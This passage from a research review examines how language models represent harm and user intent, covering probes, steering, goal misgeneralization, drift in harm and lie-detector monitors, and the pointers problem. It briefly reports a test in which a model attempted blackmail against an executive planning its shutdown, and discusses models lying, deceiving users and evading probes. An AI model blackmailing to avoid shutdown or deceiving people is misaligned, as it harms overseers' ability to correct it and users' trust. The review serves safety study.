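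Kunievsky and Evans gave 24 estimation questions to five LLaMA and Gemma models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each question had 12 versions with different details, and each version counted as a separate intent. They made 10 phrasings of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English. Across about 1.8 million answers, intent explained roughly 20% of the variation for the two smallest models and 50% for the other three. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans warn that the small models' low sensitivity to phrasing is not evidence of comprehension, since their answers hardly varied with intent either.

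These results measure behaviour, so we can infer little from them about what is inside the model. A short program that checks only for "car" or "foot" could score close to 100% on the pharmacy questions without representing what the parent wants. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that a model which adapts its answers to small but meaningful changes has a coherent internal representation of intent, but this program would also adapt its answers.

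The definition also assigns one intent to each prompt, so it tests whether a model can recognise one goal behind many sentences. If two parents type the same sentence about "the largest dose" with different goals, the definition gives them the same intent. Kunievsky and Evans accept a similar consequence when they count a question about a coin toss and a question about the sign of a random number as sharing an intent, because both ask for a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. Intent in this sense is the answer the user wants to receive, which may be quite different from what she wants to achieve with it.

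### Intent in a model's activations

Studies that look for a user's goal inside a model seem to be rare. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint, tests one simple contrast, between users who want recognition for something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and users who want criticism of it. Each message begins with a clause that indicates which the user wants ("I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt"), and all the messages end with the same words. Kwon then uses a probe to try to recover what the user wants from the activation just before the model replies.

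Kwon wrote eight pairs of opening clauses, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising words. The probe was right every time in six models from four families. A classifier that used only the words of the message was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

In a harder version, the sender never states her wish. She says either that the object is a birthday present for her mother, which suggests that she wants appreciation, or that it is going in her portfolio, which suggests that she wants it checked. The probe scored between 87% and 95% across the six models, while using the words alone gave 65%. If we treat 65% as the floor, in the way Garg proposes, the probe closed 63% to 86% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The birthday messages are also warmer than the portfolio messages, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages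 and tested it on neutral ones, then did the reverse. It scored between 63% and 83%, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the sender's wish beyond warmth, though not much in the weaker model.

The models didn't always act on this information. Three of the six gave unwanted feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted recognition. Steering along an intent direction reduced this to 2–15%. In the two models where Kwon tried 48 random directions of the same size, none had as large an effect.

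It is less clear that this direction represents what the sender wants. It didn't come from the layer where the probe worked best, and Kwon had to search for a layer where steering was effective. Among people who had asked for criticism, the same steering also cut the share who received any from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in another. This could happen because the direction represents the sender's wishes, so that the model now treats her as wanting praise, or because the direction simply suppresses criticism. Kwon argues against the second explanation by showing that the direction is almost at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is some evidence, but directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles, and two such directions can still have the same effect on behaviour.

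The method that Zhao and colleagues used for harm would be more informative. An experimenter could ask the model whether the sender wants criticism and see whether steering changes its answer. Kwon also compared people who want support with people who want a solution, and found that the model contains information about this difference but no evidence that the model uses it. The probe scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for words alone, but steering worked no better than using random directions.

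These experiments don't yet test whether a model can misrepresent a user's intent. When a model criticises the birdhouse of someone who wanted recognition, the probe shows that the model's internal state was right but the reply didn't reflect it. A misrepresentation would require a sender whose real wish differs from what her message suggests, such as someone who mentions her portfolio but only wants congratulations. Kwon wrote the messages and assigned their intents, so there were no such senders. The states may therefore represent what a typical reader would infer from the message. That inference matches what most users want, but not what the parent whose child has drunk from the bottle wants.

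### Do definition chains have a counterpart inside models?

Harm is defined in terms of interests and wellbeing, and intent in terms of goals and plans. A model could have states for all of these concepts without any connections between them that match the steps in a definition. The best-studied connection is between a kind and a broader kind, such as mammals and animals.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a simple pattern in how models represent this relation. They estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, the database that also appeared among the dictionaries above. The vector for a broader concept and the difference between it and a narrower one were roughly at right angles. With three numbers instead of thousands, the vectors might be

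animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), dog = (1, 1, 1).

Subtracting "animal", (1, 0, 0), from "mammal" leaves (0, 1, 0). This difference is at right angles to "animal", because multiplying the two number by number and adding the results gives 0. Similarly, subtracting "mammal" from "dog" leaves (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to "mammal". This resembles the traditional form of definition, in which a mammal is an animal with certain distinguishing features. The arrangement would also be useful to a model, because changing only the second number would change whether something is represented as a mammal without affecting whether it is represented as an animal.

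Park and colleagues confirmed the pattern in Gemma and Llama-3 models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found it again at every layer. In that study, the vectors for narrower and broader concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, and the difference between them was at right angles to the broader concept's vector.

However, right angles may not be evidence of a hierarchy. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even in places where it shouldn't. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "spoon" and "Tuesday" are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and that we treat their average, (1, 1, 1), as the vector for a broader concept that covers all three. Subtracting this from "dog" leaves (2, −1, −1),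 and

2 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.

We get a perfect right angle even though the broader concept is nonsense. This only requires the three words' vectors to have equal length and be at right angles to each other, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts tend to have vectors almost at right angles. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors differently, so the example doesn't refute their result, but it shows that any such result needs a comparison with arbitrary groups of words.

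*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the same hierarchy by how often words appear near one another. Among the directions along which word vectors vary most, the first separate the large branches of a hierarchy, and later ones separate smaller branches. The paper predicts this pattern from co-occurrence statistics and finds it in both simple word vectors and large language models. The arrangement therefore carries information about which kinds belong together, but a model can get that information from word co-occurrence. It doesn't show that any state in the model refers to animals, and the right angles by themselves don't show that the model uses the hierarchy or could be wrong about it.

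A hierarchy of kinds can't express the full definition of harm. An injury is a kind of harm, so the vector for "injury" might be the vector for "harm" plus a difference. But interests and defaults aren't kinds of harm, and the definition relates them to harm by comparing outcomes. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes a proposal by Hu and colleagues that concepts consist of relations that remain stable as the context changes, which they have demonstrated for numbers. This proposal is closer to conceptual role semantics, and it suggests studying how a model moves from one concept to another as it works out an answer.

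### Concepts that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use a method called the Jacobian lens to list the words that an activation disposes a model to say, even if the model never says them. The method assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say "spider" at that point or later.

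In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but it appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

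This is the clearest counterpart to following a definition, because the model goes from a description, "the animal that spins webs", to a concept, and from the concept to a further fact. It also does well on Harding's test, because the activations carry information about which animal the prompt describes, the model uses that information, and the error in the activations after the swap explains the wrong answer.

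A concept should play a role in more than one inference, so the researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to match. In a larger set that also included months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

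Other results show that a model's use of a concept depends on the task. When a model read a Spanish passage, the lens found "Spanish" among other words in the model's internal state. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that state, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The same state was present in both tasks, and the model used it in only one. A harm state could likewise affect what an assistant says when someone asks about harm, but not the code it writes.

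The researchers built vectors for many concepts, each from the model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. Only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance lay along the lens directions. Swapping this small part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A harm probe could therefore score very well while relying mainly on the remainder, which had little influence on what the model reported, and a harm direction made from averages could have the same problem.

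The lens finds only concepts named by a single token, so it could find "harm" but not "what this user is trying to achieve". It would also miss concepts that people have no word for. Most of the systematic swaps involved concrete or conventional categories. When the researchers gave the model a list of animals, the lens showed many animals that weren't on the list, so the model may represent a broad category partly through its members. If it represents harm this way, the lens will probably show familiar kinds of harm.

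There is some evidence that language models also represent more abstract concepts. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its activations, and it attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When they removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model was therefore using an internal state about whether the situation was real, a distinction that helps separate a murder in a novel from a threat.

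In one example, a user mentions having taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol), a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that the pain is gone. The two messages differ only in the number, and neither uses alarming words. While the model was still processing the words about the pain, the lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the smaller dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger one. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels".

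This contrast could separate harm from the wording of a request, but it is only one example, and the researchers didn't report a swap for it. An experimenter could replace "dangerous" with "safe" in the 8,000 mg case and see whether the assistant stops warning the user. She could then test for error with doses that the assistant misjudges on its own.

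## How does the reference of a concept drift under distribution shift?

A developer who finds a state that seems to represent harm will want to rely on it for untested requests. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train a model or probe and the inputs it receives in use. After a shift, the state may stop matching the cases people call harmful. This is reference drift, a change in what a state tracks, or a gap between what it tracks and what people thought it tracked, that appears when conditions change.

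Suppose a harm monitor agreed with human judges on 98% of texts last year and agrees on only 60% now. There are three possible explanations:

- The monitor never tracked harm. It tracked something like violent wording, which used to go with harm and often no longer does.
- The model now encodes harm differently, because of further training or because of the conversation so far, and the monitor still reads the old encoding.
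- The monitor and the model work as before, but the world has changed, or people now use the word "harm" differently.

A monitor that tracks wording needs better training examples, one that reads an old encoding needs refitting, and labels that reflect an old usage or state of the world need replacing.

### When a state always tracked something else

Jerry Fodor described the underlying problem in 1984. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever she sees a dog, and occasionally when she sees a fox in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs or foxes, and we cannot say, as we would like to, that she mistook the fox for a dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, they have not agreed on a solution.

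One proposal is that only causes operating under normal conditions, such as good light, determine what a state refers to. This doesn't help much with a harm monitor, because the normal conditions for a trained system are presumably those of its training, where harm and violent wording nearly always occurred together. Even in good light, the dog affects the brain only through its image on the retina, so the proposal also can't explain why the brain state is about the dog and not the image. Similarly, harm affects a text-trained model only through wording of some kind.

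Fodor's solution was that foxes cause the state only because dogs do, and not the other way round. This suggests testing the monitor by rewriting violent accounts of harm in calm language and checking whether it still responds. If it doesn't, harm was triggering it only through the wording.

Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Like Harding, they want researchers to study how the rest of the network uses a state, as well as what the state correlates with. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger. A larger network therefore has more directions that separate a researcher's harmful examples from her harmless ones by accident.

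A shift can expose such an accident. Suppose harm and violent wording agree in 98% of 1,000 training texts but in only 60% of 1,000 later ones.

| Type of text | Training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, violent wording | 490 | 300 |
| Harmful, calm wording | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless, violent wording | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless, calm wording | 490 | 300 |

Suppose a detector flags violent wording, and its flags are used to identify harm. Its accuracy at identifying harm falls from 98% (980 of 1,000 training texts) to 60% (600 of 1,000 later texts). The detector would still classify any given text the same way, and it identifies violent wording correctly in all 2,000 texts.

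By contrast, a detector that tracks harm but makes random errors on 5% of texts, whatever their wording, gets 95% right in both periods. A developer who chooses between the two by their accuracy on training texts will choose the detector of wording, even though it is less accurate in the later period.

Deliberately writing texts in which harm and wording disagree is a more efficient safeguard than sampling more ordinary texts. A random sample of 100 training texts would contain only two such texts on average, and there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it would contain none.

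If the two features agree in every training example, the one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which a language model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language. A harm classifier could go wrong in the same way if most harmful examples in its training data came from English forums and most harmless ones from Spanish textbooks.

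### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct in every training level, so scoring those levels more carefully wouldn't have helped.

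Even "move right" is a hypothesis about what the agents had learned. "Move towards a tall wall" would explain the same behaviour, because a wall always stood next to the coin, though further experiments favoured moving right. The part of the network that estimates future rewards and the part that chooses moves had also learned different substitutes for the coin, so a probe trained on the estimates could have misled researchers about what was guiding the agent.

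In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was a line or something yellow.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level.

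*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two fractions to define the kind of shift that causes this problem. A fraction α of training levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute, and a larger fraction β of later levels do. The risk of misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. For harm and violent wording in the table above, α is 0.02 and β is 0.4.

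*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) assumes that shifts will happen and studies agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. An assistant could ask the user or a pharmacist, but it would first have to notice something unusual. That could be difficult because a calm reply with a misplaced decimal point looks much like any other reply about a dose.

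### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI proposes that a system should notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, and then work out what its goal might have referred to. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the problem model splintering and the remedy concept extrapolation. The changes he considers range from seeing a car in a new colour to replacing an entire ontology.

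One of his examples is a system that earns rewards for pictures that show smiling people and have the word "happy" written on them. Once it can edit the writing, it can put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The system should then consider both possibilities, that the reward was for the smiles and that it was for the word.

There are always far more than two candidates, because every curve of every letter also fits the training pictures. Armstrong proposes using new, unlabeled pictures to find which features no longer occur together. The system needs separate hypotheses only for those features.

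Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game CoinRun. After normal training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards. Their algorithm then produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end of the level or that it was for reaching the coin. One version of the agent pursued both goals. For another version, a person looked at a picture representing each hypothesis and chose the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis in place of a reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

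| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The person's single choice clearly helped. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, though Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved. That agent had also practised on the new kind of level, unlike the agent with standard training. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

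Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a similar method to classify images and text, and use a few labelled examples to choose between the hypotheses. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* reports that using the second-best learning algorithm with these methods can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more hypotheses doesn't solve this.

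A system could show a developer a murder scene from a novel and a calm reply that gives the wrong dose for a child, and ask her which is harmful. Her answer would separate harm from violent wording, but not from what raters reject, because she would be acting as a rater herself. To make the second distinction, she would need a case that raters had misjudged and a way to find out what actually happened to the child.

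Developers can also use preference tuning to make a model rely less on misleading correlations. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds ties, pairs of replies where neither is better, to teach the model to ignore features that differ between the two replies. With 100 well-chosen ties, accuracy on data where the misleading features carried no information rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. With all the available ties, accuracy on the original kind of data fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the misleading features had been useful there.

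### When a conversation reverses a probe

A detector of violent wording works the same way before and after a distribution shift. But a probe can also fail because the model's activations for the same sentence change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

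They wrote yes/no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each question with both answers. They recorded the activation while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual from non-factual answers, and kept the other 10% for testing.

To summarise the probe's performance, they used a margin score:

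margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ its non-factual one. If "No" scores 2 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A probe that had lost all information about the facts would have a margin near zero. A strongly negative margin means that the information is still there but the probe reads it backwards.

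In a warm-up experiment, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every correct answer. The assistant then claimed that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for unrelated science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after these false answers. A probe for ethical answers also flipped. Both results appeared, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

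Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had found something closer to "the answer the assistant should give now" than to "the factual answer". They therefore trained a new probe to identify factual answers to questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation.

They used this more robust probe on two longer conversations, one in which an assistant discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

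The researchers also measured how often the model itself answered correctly. These figures describe its behaviour, not the probe.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

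The fall from 99.0% to 11.8% doesn't mean the model had forgotten any science, since the user had asked for wrong answers. Behaviour and probe results can also change separately. After an added exchange in which the assistant criticises its earlier claims about chakras, the probe's margin for general facts fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. After the assistant had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversation about consciousness. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of earlier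 context.

The researchers ran a separate steering experiment with a direction taken from just before the answer. With no prior conversation, pushing activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". The same push still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to answer "No". A developer who tests a steering method in one long conversation therefore can't assume that it will work in another.

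Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied few conversations and few concepts, and they don't know what mechanism produces the flips. Asking the question may itself change the activations. Because the main probe reads activations after the answer has begun, it can't show that those activations caused the answer. The steering experiment doesn't show this either, because it used a different direction at a different point in the text.

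### Role-play or a change of reference?

A negative margin has at least three interpretations. The direction may now mean the opposite of what it did, which would be a real change of reference. It may still mean "factual", while the model now wrongly represents claims about chakras as facts. Or it may always have represented what would be true according to the character the model is playing, and that character has changed.

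The results for general facts suggest that the direction's meaning did not simply reverse. If the direction now meant "non-factual", the question about sound in space should have flipped along with the questions about chakras. The character explains both results, since someone who believes in chakras can also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading, partly because of a conversation in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's output switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. People rarely change their beliefs that quickly, so the switching looks more like role-play.

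If this reading is right, the probe has the same problem as the detector of violent wording. An ordinary assistant's character mostly agrees with the facts, so a probe trained on ordinary questions can't distinguish the two. The distribution shift would then have exposed an old mistake about what the state represents, rather than caused the reference to drift.

The steering result is a reason to think that some reference did change, though it comes from one conversation. When steering along the same direction has opposite effects in two conversations, the rest of the network is using that direction differently, and on theories such as Shea's, the content of a state depends partly on how the network uses it.

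There is clearer evidence that models can re-encode facts without losing them. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie, and measured the direction from false statements to true ones at each layer. The directions for the two conditions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge in the middle layers, and were almost opposite by the later layers. True and false statements stayed easy to separate in both conditions, but a probe trained on honest answers at a late layer would have mistaken true statements for false ones, and vice versa, when the model was told to lie.

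The same rotation appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's position, a task that involves no lying. The rotation may therefore be a general way of adapting a representation to a task. A small number of attention heads produced both the lies and much of the rotation. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two share a cause, not as proof that the rotation causes the lies.

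In their experiments, an early enough layer still gave the honest reading. Lampinen and colleagues found no such layer in their conversations, because the flip was present as soon as the probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network. The two studies used different models and prompts, so we don't know whether a long conversation affects a model differently from an instruction to lie.

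Further training can also change how a model encodes a concept. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed harm probe stopped flagging harmful replies during fine-tuning, even though harmful and harmless replies remained separable.

### Lie detectors outside their training data

Probes that detect lies provide another test of the role-play reading, because a model can play a character whose beliefs are false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which gave half of them while playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

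A probe could do well on these answers just by detecting which character was speaking. The researchers therefore also made a version that attributed the ordinary assistant's true answers to the character, so that both kinds of answer followed the same instructions. Many of the eight existing probes failed, especially in this version.

Three further tests examined what the probes had been tracking. In one, the false answer follows the user's formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "[11]" and "(13)". In another, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the third, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief. Every existing probe failed at least one test. Like the CoinRun agents, the probes had learned something that correlated with the target in training.

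Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. The probe passed all three tests and was the best at separating true answers from false ones. So when a short prompt makes a model play a flat-earther, its activations still contain what it would say as an ordinary assistant. This is more evidence that such a prompt makes the model role-play rather than change its beliefs.

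A single average can hide failures of this kind. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, where guessing gives 0.5. On data like their training data, three of five deception probes scored a perfect 1.000. On two new datasets taken together, the best probe scored 0.722. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one of these datasets, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, which involved role-play.

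The easier set resembled the training data in that the assistant's honest and deceptive answers were word for word the same and only the instructions differed. In the role-play set, the answers themselves differed. A probe from another group reached 0.964 on role-play with a much larger model, so model size may also matter. More generally, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that good average accuracy on new data can hide groups of cases where a shortcut fails.

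### When the world or the word changes

Sometimes a model's concept of harm becomes outdated because people's standards change, even though neither the model nor the probe is at fault. Teachers used to cane pupils, and many adults thought it did the children good, but most people now call it harm. A model trained only on text from when caning was common might sort cases exactly as its community did and still be wrong by today's standards.

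As with thalidomide, we can say either that caning was always harmful and people eventually noticed, or that the reference of "harm" changed when the community's judgement did. Either way, a model with fixed weights applies the old judgement until someone retrains it or includes the new one in its input.

Armstrong mentions a similar change in a moral idea. The men who wrote in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal didn't intend women to vote, but he thinks their words lead fairly directly to votes for women. He regards this as a successful extrapolation and says that others have failed. An assistant therefore shouldn't follow every change in usage. If a company began to call criticism of its products "harmful", an assistant that adopted this usage would protect the company from its customers' criticism.

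What is harmful can change while the meaning of "harm" stays the same. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the strength of its paracetamol syrup. Advice to give 5 ml was safe last year and may now be dangerous. If an assistant still gives that advice, its concept of harm may be fine, but its information about the syrup is out of date.

User intent changes in this way too. When assistants could only write text, someone who typed "sort out my inbox" wanted advice. Now that some assistants can delete messages, someone who types the same thing may want the assistant to do the sorting. The most likely purpose of a request therefore depends on what assistants can do.

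### Finding out which change has happened

To find out why the harm monitor's accuracy fell from 98% to 60%, a developer needs a stored set of old texts, with their labels and activations. Write x for a text, y for people's verdict on whether it is harmful, and h(x) for the activation that the monitor reads. The explanations differ in what has changed:

| Explanation | Mix of texts, P(x) | Verdict on a given text, P(y given x) | Activation, h(x) |
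|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor always tracked wording | Changed | Same | Same |
| The model re-encoded harm | Possibly the same | Same | Changed |
| The world or the usage changed | Possibly the same | Changed | Same |

She can first ask people to judge the old texts again. If their verdicts differ from the stored ones, she should add a full account of what happened to everyone involved and ask once more. If people still disagree with the old verdicts, they are using "harm" differently. If the disagreement disappears, they use the word the same way, and the world or their information about it has changed. In the syrup example, everyone last year would have agreed that a double dose is dangerous, so a description that states the amount of paracetamol would get the same verdict in both years.

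Next, she runs the current model on the old texts and compares the activations with the stored ones to detect the effects of fine-tuning. To detect the effects of context, she puts the same texts at the end of long conversations, including role-play. If the monitor fails but a new probe can separate harmful from harmless texts, the information is still in the model's activations, but its location has changed.

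If the old texts still get the same verdicts and scores, the monitor probably never tracked harm. She can check this with texts from the two mismatched rows of the earlier table, reporting each row's results separately. For intent, the mismatched cases are users whose goals differ from what their wording suggests, and she has to ask those users what they wanted.

New texts often arrive without verdicts. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses such texts to test for shifts that reduce a classifier's accuracy, which is what "harmful" means in the title. The method trains a second classifier to perform well on the old data but disagree with the original as much as possible on the new data. If the second classifier can disagree a lot, the old data don't determine the right answers for the new texts, and the developer should collect verdicts before relying on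 the monitor.

More than one change can happen at once, and refitting the probe may only hide the problem. A probe refitted on role-play conversations in which every harmful reply comes from a villain may learn to detect villains instead of harm. Even if it finds a direction that predicts harm well, that direction may not be the best one for steering (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). The new probe therefore needs its own steering tests and its own test cases in which villains and harm don't coincide.

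## How can a concept be carried from one world model to another?

When a harm probe stops working, a developer can train a new one if people can still label which new examples are harmful. Labelling becomes harder if the system now describes the world in terms that people don't recognise. An ontology change replaces a world model's basic kinds of things with others, as when physicists stopped treating atoms as indivisible and began to describe them as nuclei surrounded by electrons. After such a change, a rule about harm that mentions the old kinds may no longer apply to anything in the model.

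An assistant has a similar difficulty from the start, because the parent who asks it for help has her own world model. Hers contains children, fevers and livers, and the assistant's may divide the world up differently. So a concept may have to pass from a person's world model to an AI's, and later from the AI's old model to its new one. Both transfers need a translation, which is a rule for deciding whether a situation described in the second model counts as harm in the first.

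### Wentworth's pointers problem

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables in their own world models. We care about other people, trees and cars, which we infer from light and sound. We also care about things we may never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is happy.

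Suppose a three-year-old has drunk from the paracetamol bottle, and her mother's model of the situation has three variables:

amount swallowed → state of the liver (Z) → how the child looks (X).

The mother sees X, but what she values is U(Z), which we can set at 1 if the liver is healthy and 0 if it is damaged. She thinks that this amount damages the liver in half of all children. By the second day, she expects a child with a damaged liver to look ill 80% of the time, and a child with a healthy liver to look ill 10% of the time. If her daughter looks well, the mother's probability that the liver is healthy is

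(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 82%.

If her daughter looks ill, the same calculation gives 11%.

The assistant can recommend a syrup that hides the symptoms but doesn't protect the liver, or an antidote that protects the liver but makes the child vomit. The mother knows nothing about either medicine and judges them only by how her daughter looks.

| Advice | How the child looks | Mother's estimate that the liver is healthy | Actual chance |
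|---|---|---|---|
| Syrup | Well | 82% | 50% |
| Antidote | Ill | 11% | 95% |

An assistant that maximises the mother's estimate of U(Z) recommends the syrup, and one that maximises U(Z) itself recommends the antidote.

Wentworth's example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves on the news, but they don't notice a genocide the pictures leave out. The AI learns that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict what each action leads to. Watching how people behave doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices depend on their estimates of the world. Their choices also can't reveal how much they value the happiness of someone they can never affect.

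To maximise U(Z), the assistant has to know what Z corresponds to in its own model. The pointers problem is to specify which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. According to Wentworth, an AI that uses the person's model will share her mistakes and predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables her values depend on.

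### When the second model has no matching variable

Abram Demski discusses such a case in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). According to Demski, many psychologists think that depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition behind a patient's symptoms. An AI whose model contained only these problems and the links between them might be better at treating patients, but it would have no variable for the depression they want to be rid of. It shouldn't respond by convincing patients that their depression has gone, or by going back to their cruder model.

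Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may not be a good one, and proposes the condition that the patient must believe the AI's estimate of how depressed she is tracks how depressed she actually is. It isn't enough for the AI's estimate to agree with hers, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her. She can accept that the AI knows better than she does, as she might with an outstanding psychiatrist. The mother in our example could likewise accept that a hospital laboratory tracks her daughter's liver better than she can. This condition makes the standard of accuracy depend on what the person believes about the AI, so it works badly if the AI can influence those beliefs.

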